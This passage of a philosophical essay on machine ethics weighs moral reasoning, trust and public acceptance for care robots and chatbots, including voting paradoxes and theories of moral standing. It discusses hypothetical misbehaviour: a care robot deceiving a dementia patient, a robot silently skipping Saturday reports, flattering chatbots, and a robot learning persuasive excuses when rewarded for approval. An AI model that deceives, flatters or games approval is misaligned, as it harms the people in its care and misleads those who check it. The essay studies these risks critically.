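Formosa and Ryan also argue that people who blame robots must be able to feel let down by them, and therefore to trust them, not just rely on them. This is doubtful, because people may blame a robot out of habit without believing that it owed them anything. They also mention a case in which moral reasoning could make a robot less trustworthy. A care robot might, for moral reasons, deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

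They conclude that trust is neither a reason for nor a reason against moral machines in general. This answers the objection, but it also gives up the argument that machines should be moral because people will trust them. Their better argument is that safety is sometimes not enough. When there is no time or good way to ask a human, a machine may need moral reasoning if doing nothing would allow harm, if it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or if safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy. A self-driving car, for example, may have to choose between two people's safety in a fraction of a second.

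Critics would rather restrict where machines work than give them moral reasoning. Robbins has suggested keeping self-driving cars in special zones closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, with road signs the cars can read in any weather. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to more dangerous human drivers, and that a person or an animal could still get in. Sison and Redín (2021) observe in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that neither side explicitly argues from a particular school of ethics. Much of the dispute is over the practical question of how far people can simplify a machine's surroundings before the machine stops being useful.

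Even if moral machines did win trust, a machine that only *seemed* moral could win just as much, probably at a lower cost. People can't see a machine's moral reasoning, so they would have to judge it by its behaviour, its explanations or what the company says about it. Misselhorn warns that people could use the term "Artificial Morality" suggestively, to increase unwarranted acceptance of these machines. She adds that the machines' unpredictability makes it reasonable to call them agents, but is also a good reason not to rely on them blindly.

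Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them, which may help sales. They propose a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills, but would let academic research continue. Misselhorn considers a moratorium reasonable while the main objections remain unanswered, but she points out that a company could sell a car that makes moral decisions without describing it as a moral agent. Banning the label might even make matters worse, because buyers would no longer know that the car was making such decisions.

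### What ethicists think

Researchers in the field disagree about whether moral machines would increase trust. For *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) invited scholars who had published on ethics to rank 45 statements on a scale from −5 to +5. Participants could put only a limited number of statements at each point, so they had to decide which mattered most to them. The researchers then looked for people who had ranked the statements similarly, and found five main perspectives. The survey's supplementary information gives a typical ranking for each. The statements below are shortened.

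| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress requires artificial morality | +4 | −4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Artificial moral agents increase public trust | +4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| We need safe, law-abiding machines, not full ethical agents | −3 | +3 | −2 | +4 | −3 |
| Safety features, codes, certification and limits on use are enough to prevent harm | −4 | −2 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
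| Machines will be better moral agents than humans | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | +4 |
| Machines should use society's preferences in a dilemma | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

The statement about trust ranks highly only in the first perspective. One participant who shared that perspective wrote that systems that behave morally "are more likely to garner trust than those without". In the other perspectives, the statement is near the middle of the scale, which suggests that the people who held them did not consider it very important either way.

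The second and fourth perspectives favour safe machines over full ethical agents, much as van Wynsberghe and Robbins do. But none of the five perspectives includes the view that safety features, codes of conduct, certification and limits on use are enough to stop machines from hurting people. The field therefore does not seem to be divided between people who want safety and people who want morality.

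The method identifies patterns of opinion but doesn't measure how many experts hold each one. Four of the five perspectives doubt or ignore the trust argument, but this doesn't mean that four-fifths of experts do. The scores also contain some error. One participant ranked a statement about existential risk at −5 and then explained that it should have been at +5.

### Letting the public decide

The use of society's preferences ranks no higher than the middle of the scale from any of the five perspectives. Its supporters argue that philosophers don't agree on a moral theory and a machine has to act on something, so it should do what people collectively judge to be right. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* lists a 2018 paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by several of the Moral Machine's researchers and others. Developers of language models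 do something similar when they train a model on many people's ratings of its answers.

Survey respondents who hold the second and fourth perspectives give some weight to the objection that basing machine ethics on society's preferences derives an "ought" from an "is". Those who hold the fifth perspective, who rank society's preferences lowest, do not. They expect machines to become better moral agents than humans, so they have little reason to want machines to copy the majority.

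Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that letting the public decide still requires moral choices, because someone has to choose whose views count, how to collect them and how to combine them. Each of these choices affects the result. Designers may make important moral decisions without noticing, or hide them inside a trained model where nobody else can challenge them.

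The rule for combining views matters even when everyone's views are known. Suppose three residents vote on what the medicine robot should tell the doctor:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Every refusal | Only dangerous refusals | Nothing |
| Bea | Only dangerous refusals | Nothing | Every refusal |
| Cyril | Nothing | Every refusal | Only dangerous refusals |

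Cyril values his privacy most, but if the robot must report something, he doesn't want it to judge which refusals are dangerous. Two of the three residents prefer reporting every refusal to reporting only dangerous ones, two prefer reporting only dangerous ones to reporting nothing, and two prefer reporting nothing to reporting every refusal. So whichever of these policies the robot follows, a majority prefers another.

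The manager could have the residents vote between two of the policies, and then between the winner and the third. If she starts with "every refusal" against "only dangerous refusals", "nothing" wins in the end. If she starts with "only dangerous refusals" against "nothing", "every refusal" wins. She can get any of the three results by choosing the order, and then tell the doctor that the residents decided.

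A better voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. Baum and Slavkovik cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that, when there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet three modest conditions at once. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The second is that the group's ranking of two options should not depend on what people think of a third. The third is that no single person's ranking should always decide the outcome. A designer has to give up at least one of these conditions, and choosing which one is partly a moral question.

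The same difficulty arises when a machine combines moral considerations instead of votes. Baum and Slavkovik imagine a program deciding whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up has one point against it and two in its favour, because the photograph is historically important and in the public domain. A program that permits any option with at least two favourable points would leave the photograph up. A program that rejects any option with an unfavourable point would permit neither, although it has to choose one. Asking the public which considerations matter would not tell the designers which rule to use.

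Some decisions may not belong to the group. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which gives individuals the final say on certain matters. If someone thinks nudity is wrong, their phone can block it for them whatever most users think. Ada and Bea could outvote Cyril on whether the robot reports his skipped vitamin pills, but it isn't obvious that they should have a vote. Sen proved that this condition can conflict with other reasonable ones, so it can't always hold.

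A defender of aggregation could reply that elections have the same problems. Someone had to decide who may vote and how to count the votes, and most people still think an elected government has more right to make laws than an unelected engineer. This is a good argument against abandoning public input, but Baum and Slavkovik don't want to abandon it. They want designers to state their assumptions, let others examine them and revise the procedure when it goes wrong. Elections also come with courts, constitutional rights and public debate, while most people who judged the Moral Machine's accident scenarios probably had no idea that anyone might treat their choices as a guide to policy.

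### The user's values and the law's

Misselhorn contrasts care systems, which follow each user's values, with cars, which follow generally binding rules. The same distinction applies to other machines, depending on whether they affect only their user or also other people's vital interests. Binding rules are possible even when people disagree about ethics. Her example is German law on abortion and assisted dying, which most people find morally acceptable even though many disagree with parts of it. The law can also change, as it did in 2020 when the Constitutional Court overturned a general ban on assisted suicide.

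However, she sees an important difference, because abortion laws set limits within which people make their own decisions, whereas a rule for a car in an unavoidable crash would determine exactly whom it hits. Partly for this reason, she holds that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, and thinks society should consider self-driving cars carefully with this in mind. This condition is hard to meet, because a car that brakes too late will still hit someone, whether or not its designers have decided whom.

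Misselhorn compares a personalised care system to a prosthesis, because it helps people with physical limitations to live by their own moral standards. She wants it used only for people who can still make basic decisions about their lives, and she thinks nobody should have to accept care from a robot. These limits rule out installing robots in a care home and waiting for people to get used to them, which would be the easiest way to gain acceptance.

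The medicine robot belongs partly to each category. It is a private robot when it asks Cyril about his vitamin pill, and he can reasonably decide that it should not share his answer. When it passes a neighbour's child in the corridor a minute later, he doesn't get to decide how close it may come to her. His heart drug is harder to classify because the risk is mostly his, but a nurse may have to answer for his death if the robot tells no one.

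A chatbot's answers can affect people other than its user, although it can look even more private because only one person is talking to it. When a woman asks whether she owes her sister an apology, the answer affects both of them. If the chatbot simply follows the user's values, it may tell her that she doesn't, even though her sister had no say in how the chatbot was set up.

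## Whether the two problems can be separated

A chatbot that always takes its user's side can win her loyalty while ignoring her sister's interests. Cases like this make it natural to treat good conduct and acceptance as different problems. Kušić and Nurkić divide the two without arguing for the division, but the experiments suggest an argument:

1. A machine can act well and people can still reject it.
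2. A machine can act badly and people can still accept it.
3. Evidence that a machine acts well does not establish that people accept it, or the reverse.
4. A change in design can improve a machine's conduct without making it more accepted, or the reverse.

If all this is true, making machines act well and getting people to accept them seem to be separate problems.

### Four medicine robots

The medicine robot could end up in any of four situations:

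| | The home accepts the robot | The home rejects the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts well | It reports a refused heart drug but not a refused vitamin pill, and residents let it in every morning | It does the same, but residents lock their doors and nurses carry the pills themselves |
| The robot acts badly | It reports no refusals on Saturdays, and everyone likes it because it never makes trouble | It reports no refusals on Saturdays, a resident falls ill, and her family insists on its removal |

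There is some evidence for each step of the argument. Bigman and Gray found that people were less willing to let a computer than a doctor decide about a child's surgery, even when the child recovered. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted flattering chatbots more, even though the flattery made people less willing to make amends. In the laptop experiments, advice from the same model moved people both towards keeping a promise and towards breaking it, so its influence did not show that the advice was right. The moving mouth on Terada and Takeuchi's robot raised people's offers, although the robot's behaviour in the game stayed the same.

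The argument shows that good behavior and acceptance can occur separately, but not that they are unrelated. Suppose 100 care homes each use a robot. In 40 homes the robot acts well and the home accepts it, and in another 40 it acts badly and the home rejects it. In 10 homes the robot acts well but the home rejects it, and in the last 10 it acts badly but the home accepts it. Of the 50 accepted robots, 40 act well, so someone who knew only that a home accepted its robot would be right four times out of five in guessing that the robot acted well.

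These figures are invented, and the real ones could be very different. They show that good conduct and acceptance can usually occur together even if some homes have one without the other. If the two do usually occur together, they may have common causes. The argument therefore shows that a machine can succeed in two different ways, but not that engineers can work on one and ignore the other.

### If society's norms define good conduct

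Whether a machine can act well and still face rejection depends on what "acting well" means. Kušić and Nurkić want machines to make decisions "in accordance with the society's norms and moral standards". They also ask for "socially correct judgements and ethically functional behaviour", where "socially" describes the machine's judgements, not how people receive them. Malle (2015), in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, calls morality "a system of norms that a community adopts" to bring its members' behaviour into line with its interests. If the community makes the norms, it is hard to see how a machine could act well and the community still reject it, because there seems to be no other standard for saying that the machine acted well.

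One reason to separate the two problems is that people can reject a machine without objecting to its conduct. Residents might agree that the robot was right to call the doctor and still not want it around, because its motor keeps them awake or it replaced a nurse they liked.

The two problems are harder to separate when people object to the conduct itself, but a community can misapply its own norms. Football fans accept the offside rule and still boo a referee who applies it correctly against their team. Suppose the residents agree that the doctor should hear about any refusal that puts someone's life at risk. The robot reports that Cyril has refused his heart drug. His neighbours think it was only the vitamin pill, and they demand that the manager switch the robot off. The robot acted well by their own norm, and they would probably admit this if they knew the facts. People also misapply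 norms when they make exceptions for their friends, or when they have never thought about what a norm implies.

Communities also contain smaller groups with their own norms. Malle discusses soldiers who do not report a comrade's human rights violations out of loyalty to their unit. A robot in the unit might report the violations, but he expects that the unit would then reject it for disloyalty. The soldiers are applying the norm of loyalty correctly, but it conflicts with the norms of a larger community. Someone has to judge which norms matter more to decide whether the robot acted well.

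Malle clearly does not think that a group's approval makes conduct right. He hopes that robots will politely and fearlessly refuse immoral requests and unlawful orders, and that their example will give human whistle-blowers courage. His definition, as one would expect from a psychologist, describes what norms do for a community and leaves open whether a particular community's norms are good.

The two problems are harder to separate for someone who holds that norms alone make conduct right. A community might know all the facts, have thought about them carefully and still hold that no machine should enter a bedroom at night. On this view, a robot that comes in at night acts badly, however well it handles the pills. The same norm makes its conduct wrong and leads the community to reject it, so in this case the two problems merge.

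People may well have special norms for machines. Malle reports that in trolley experiments he and his colleagues published in 2015, 65% of participants thought it permissible for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and 78% thought it permissible for a robot. They gave these answers before learning what the agent did. Among those who learned that the agent had made the sacrifice, 49% thought the human had acted wrongly, but only 13% thought the robot had. In the later missile study, however, people wanted much the same conduct from a pilot, a drone and an AI, so such norms may be limited to certain situations. Where they exist, the standard for each machine depends partly on what people will accept from machines in general. People can still reject a particular robot that meets this standard, or like one that falls short of it.

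### Standing that depends on relationships

Some philosophers connect the two problems in another way. They think a machine's moral standing depends partly on how people relate to it, not just on its own properties.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, proposes judging machines by how they appear, as people already judge each other. Philosophers usually say that a moral agent must choose freely and know right from wrong, and that this requires consciousness, but nobody can inspect another person's consciousness. A court deciding whether a defendant acted freely reconstructs the crime and considers how the defendant appears, and society more or less accepts its conclusions. Coeckelbergh argues that if a robot appears to have the capacities of a human moral agent, people are likewise justified in holding it "virtually" responsible, whether or not it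 has a mind. The blame and punishment should then be virtual too, so the robot need only appear to be unhappy about them.

In 2009 Coeckelbergh thought that no robot appeared to be a moral agent and that none was likely to soon. He held that until one did, people should blame the users and designers. Today's chatbots, which can discuss a dilemma at length and apologise for a mistake, come much closer to appearing to be moral agents.

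A related question is whether robots could be moral patients, and Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describes several positions on it. Some philosophers think it depends on whether a robot is conscious or has feelings. John Danaher thinks it is enough for a robot to behave consistently like a being with moral status. Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take a relational view, on which it depends on whether people treat robots with moral consideration and welcome them into the moral community. Vincent Müller considers this deeply misguided. He thinks someone who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner but can no more wrong the robot than they could wrong a toaster.

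Kušić and Nurkić examine how people treat a robot to learn whether people regard it as a moral agent. If the relational view of agency is correct, this part of social functionality does more than they suppose, because being treated as an agent also helps to make the robot one.

This still would not make its conduct good. Many people with undisputed moral standing behave badly, and others can hold them to account because they have that standing. A robot that a care home has welcomed as a member of staff can also fail to report a refusal. Coeckelbergh also holds that some ways of ascribing responsibility are better than others, and that people should ascribe it in proportion to the features a machine appears to have. A nurse who blames the robot after seeing it appear to weigh a refusal has better grounds than one who blames a vacuum cleaner for getting stuck, even though both are judging by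 appearances.

In *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, Torrance (2014) responds to the relational view with a realist one, on which a being's moral status, especially as a patient, is closely tied to its capacity for conscious satisfaction or suffering, and this capacity is an objective fact about it. Torrance accepts that machines that appear conscious may well come to play moral roles in society. But this leaves open what a machine can actually experience, and Torrance expects scientific research to work out which features matter.

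Suppose two homes have the same model of robot. In one, residents thank it and apologise when they bump into it, and in the other they kick it. The relational view implies that the two robots may differ in moral standing. A realist holds that they have the same standing, and that if robots of this model can suffer, the residents of the second home are wronging theirs even if nobody there believes it. The realist answer seems better here, because a being that can suffer needs protection most when the people around it do not care. A defender of the relational view can reply that nobody knows how to detect suffering in a machine, so the realist's criterion may be of no practical use. This is a serious difficulty, but whether a robot can suffer does not depend on whether anyone can detect it.

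Whether the robot can suffer matters more for how people should treat it than for how it should act. For example, it makes little difference to whether the robot should report that a resident has refused her heart medication.

### Which practices should include machines

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that philosophers should stop asking what makes something a moral agent and whether machines qualify. They think participants in this debate often use different concepts of agency without noticing, and that the debate gives little guidance to people deciding how to use machines. They suggest asking instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility.

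A care home has many such practices. Someone has to carry the pills, judge whether a refusal is dangerous, speak at the staff meeting between shifts, and answer the family's questions after a mistake. The manager could include the robot in only some of these. If it keeps accurate records, she might let it report at the staff meeting but still insist that a person speak to the daughter of the woman who fell ill, because the daughter needs to hear from someone who can take responsibility.

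Each of these decisions depends on both conduct and acceptance. Having the robot speak at the meeting is pointless if its reports are wrong or if the nurses leave the room when it starts. But conduct and acceptance remain separate problems, because the manager needs different information about each. Even both kinds of information together would not tell her whether she *ought* to include the robot, which is a question of acceptability.

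The proposal also has what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also keep out some people who belong in it. For example, a care home might let only those who can explain their reasons take part in decisions about care. This would exclude a simple robot, but also a resident who can no longer speak clearly, and it would admit a fluent chatbot. Behdadi and Munthe are not sure how serious the problem is, but they think their approach has to address it.

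### Abilities that serve both ends

Another objection to separating the problems is that some abilities help a machine both to act well and to gain acceptance. Kušić and Nurkić themselves end their survey by calling emotions and other human capacities indispensable to artificial moral agents, "not only because of their social acceptance but for their better functionality". They reason that emotions move people to act, so a machine without compassion or guilt may be less likely to help, but they admit that nobody has examined the question in detail.

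Malle is less convinced that good conduct requires emotion. People need empathy partly to overcome their selfishness, but engineers could build a robot with no selfish desires to overcome. He also finds little evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgement. However, he thinks unselfish goals cannot easily replace at least one function of empathy, creating trust. People trust someone who responds to another's suffering far more than someone who assesses the situation coldly, even if the assessment is correct.

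A robot can recognise feelings without displaying any, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Suppose a resident refuses her heart drug because it made her dizzy yesterday and she is afraid of falling. A robot that recognises her fear can tell the doctor about the dizziness, which may lead to a better prescription. A sympathetic voice alone would not have this effect, so some emotional abilities do more to make a robot accepted than to improve its conduct.

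The two problems are harder to separate for other abilities. Malle asks what it would mean for a robot to care about someone, and suggests looking at behaviour that people regard as caring, such as paying attention to a person, giving her priority and helping her. A robot that reliably did these things for residents would both be acting well and give them good reason to trust it. Making a robot appear to reciprocate because people enjoy it is different. Nyholm reports Aimee van Wynsberghe's objection that a robot can't have a truly reciprocal relationship, so using reciprocity to gain acceptance relies on deception.

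Moral communication is probably the best example of an ability that helps a machine both function ethically and gain acceptance. Malle counts it as part of moral competence because he thinks the most important social function of morality is to let people regulate one another's behaviour, which takes more than good private judgement. A robot that explains its mistakes lets a nurse correct them, and also gives her reason to believe that correcting it is worthwhile.

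A robot also has to choose its words when it criticises someone else. Malle describes a study in which 300 people rated 28 verbs of moral criticism on 12 properties, such as how strong the critic's feelings were and how public the act was. Most of the variation came from how intense the criticism was and whether the critic addressed the offender or someone else. If a nurse forgets a dose, the robot could remind her quietly or denounce her to the manager. Too harsh a response might lead her to switch the robot off, while a very timid one might leave the patient without the drug, so in this case tact serves the patient as well as the robot's reputation. Malle thinks a calm warning that only the nurse can hear might make her less defensive.

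Malle and Scheutz write that robots in social roles need some moral competence to ensure "safety, acceptance, and justified trust". Justified trust requires both that people trust the robot and that the robot deserves it, so a care home could not achieve it by working on only one of the two problems. But the word "justified" is needed because trust and good conduct do not always go together.

Even communication can serve acceptance at the expense of ethical conduct. Malle suggests that a robot could anticipate what might worry people about a planned action and check whether it can offer an acceptable explanation. If it can, the action has passed what he calls a social criterion for moral behaviour. This check is useful if the explanation gives the robot's real reasons, and Malle hopes that truthful explanations will be the default. But if designers reward the robot whenever people accept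 its explanation, it may learn to find an excuse for anything. It would then be more persuasive and more accepted, but it would behave worse.

### Machines that only need to seem moral

Some critics think the field has confused the two problems from the beginning. Allen and colleagues set the goal of building a machine that acts "as if" it were a moral agent. Engineers who pursue that goal need to know what moral behaviour looks like, and they often find out by collecting people's judgements and looking for patterns. They may then test the machine by asking whether people approve of what it does. Their measure of good conduct is then a measure of acceptance, so a machine could hardly do well on one and badly on the other.

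The critics also say that copying the results of moral decisions leaves out the process of justification. People ask themselves what they should do, explain their answers to others and sometimes change their norms as a result. The reasons for an act can also change what kind of act it is. Bringing a resident her favourite biscuits is kind, but not if the aim is to be named in her will. A machine that has learned only which acts people usually approve of may not distinguish between the two cases.

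The complaint that a machine merely seems moral is a good criticism of any developer who uses approval both to train a machine and to test it. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between seeming moral and acting well, because it assumes that the two differ. Critics who make this complaint therefore have good reason to want the two measured separately.

A defender of the "as if" approach could reply that we can judge others only by their outward behaviour, as Coeckelbergh argues about people. This is mostly true of today's machines too, since methods for examining what happens inside a model are still unreliable. But some outward evidence is much better than the rest. A resident who talks to the robot for five minutes each morning sees that it is polite. An inspector who has compared six months of its rounds with the doctor's notes, and has staged refusals on different days of the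 week, may find that it reports no refusals on Saturdays. The inspector knows far more about the robot's conduct than the resident does, without having looked inside it. A thorough check of behaviour can therefore distinguish being good from seeming good, at least in part, without access to a hidden mind.

### Two measurements and the order of work

The two problems can be separated only to a modest extent. Good conduct and acceptance need different measurements and fail in different ways, but many of the same things influence both. Combining them in one score would be a mistake. Suppose a home with 50 residents tests each of two robots with 50 staged refusals. The first robot handles 45 correctly, but only 25 residents let it into their rooms. The second handles 25 correctly, and 45 residents let it in. Both average 70%, but the manager should take the second robot off its round immediately.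 With the first, she has time to find out what the residents dislike and whether they have noticed a fault that the staged refusals missed.

Because the causes overlap, it is also risky to solve one problem before starting on the other. Kušić and Nurkić write that the problem of acceptance comes after resolving whether machines can be moral agents. They also say that machines need moral behaviour whether or not society accepts them, because machines' decisions affect people. This is a good reason not to postpone the engineering, but it could encourage engineers to finish a machine before asking whether people want it.

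Malle instead recommends that researchers continuously gather evidence, while they build moral abilities into robots, on whether the robots are suitable and whether people accept them as social partners. He argues that it would be "too late" to start studying people's expectations once robots hold positions in which they face difficult moral decisions. By then a company may have sold thousands of robots that handle refusals in a way residents find intolerable, and it will be tempted to persuade the residents to accept this behavior rather than change it.

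Early objections from residents, such as a complaint about privacy, can also help the engineers correct their idea of good conduct while the system is still easy to change. But the residents may be wrong, since they might also object to reports that could save a neighbour's life.

Measuring acceptance constantly has its own danger, because a company will probably try to increase whatever it measures every week. Malle wants scientific research, free of any pressure to sell products, to guide the design of moral robots, and wants society to deliberate about their use. Few companies work under such conditions. A more practical safeguard is to retest conduct after every change developers make to increase acceptance. Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, so developers who train the medicine robot this way should repeat the staged refusals before it goes back on its round.
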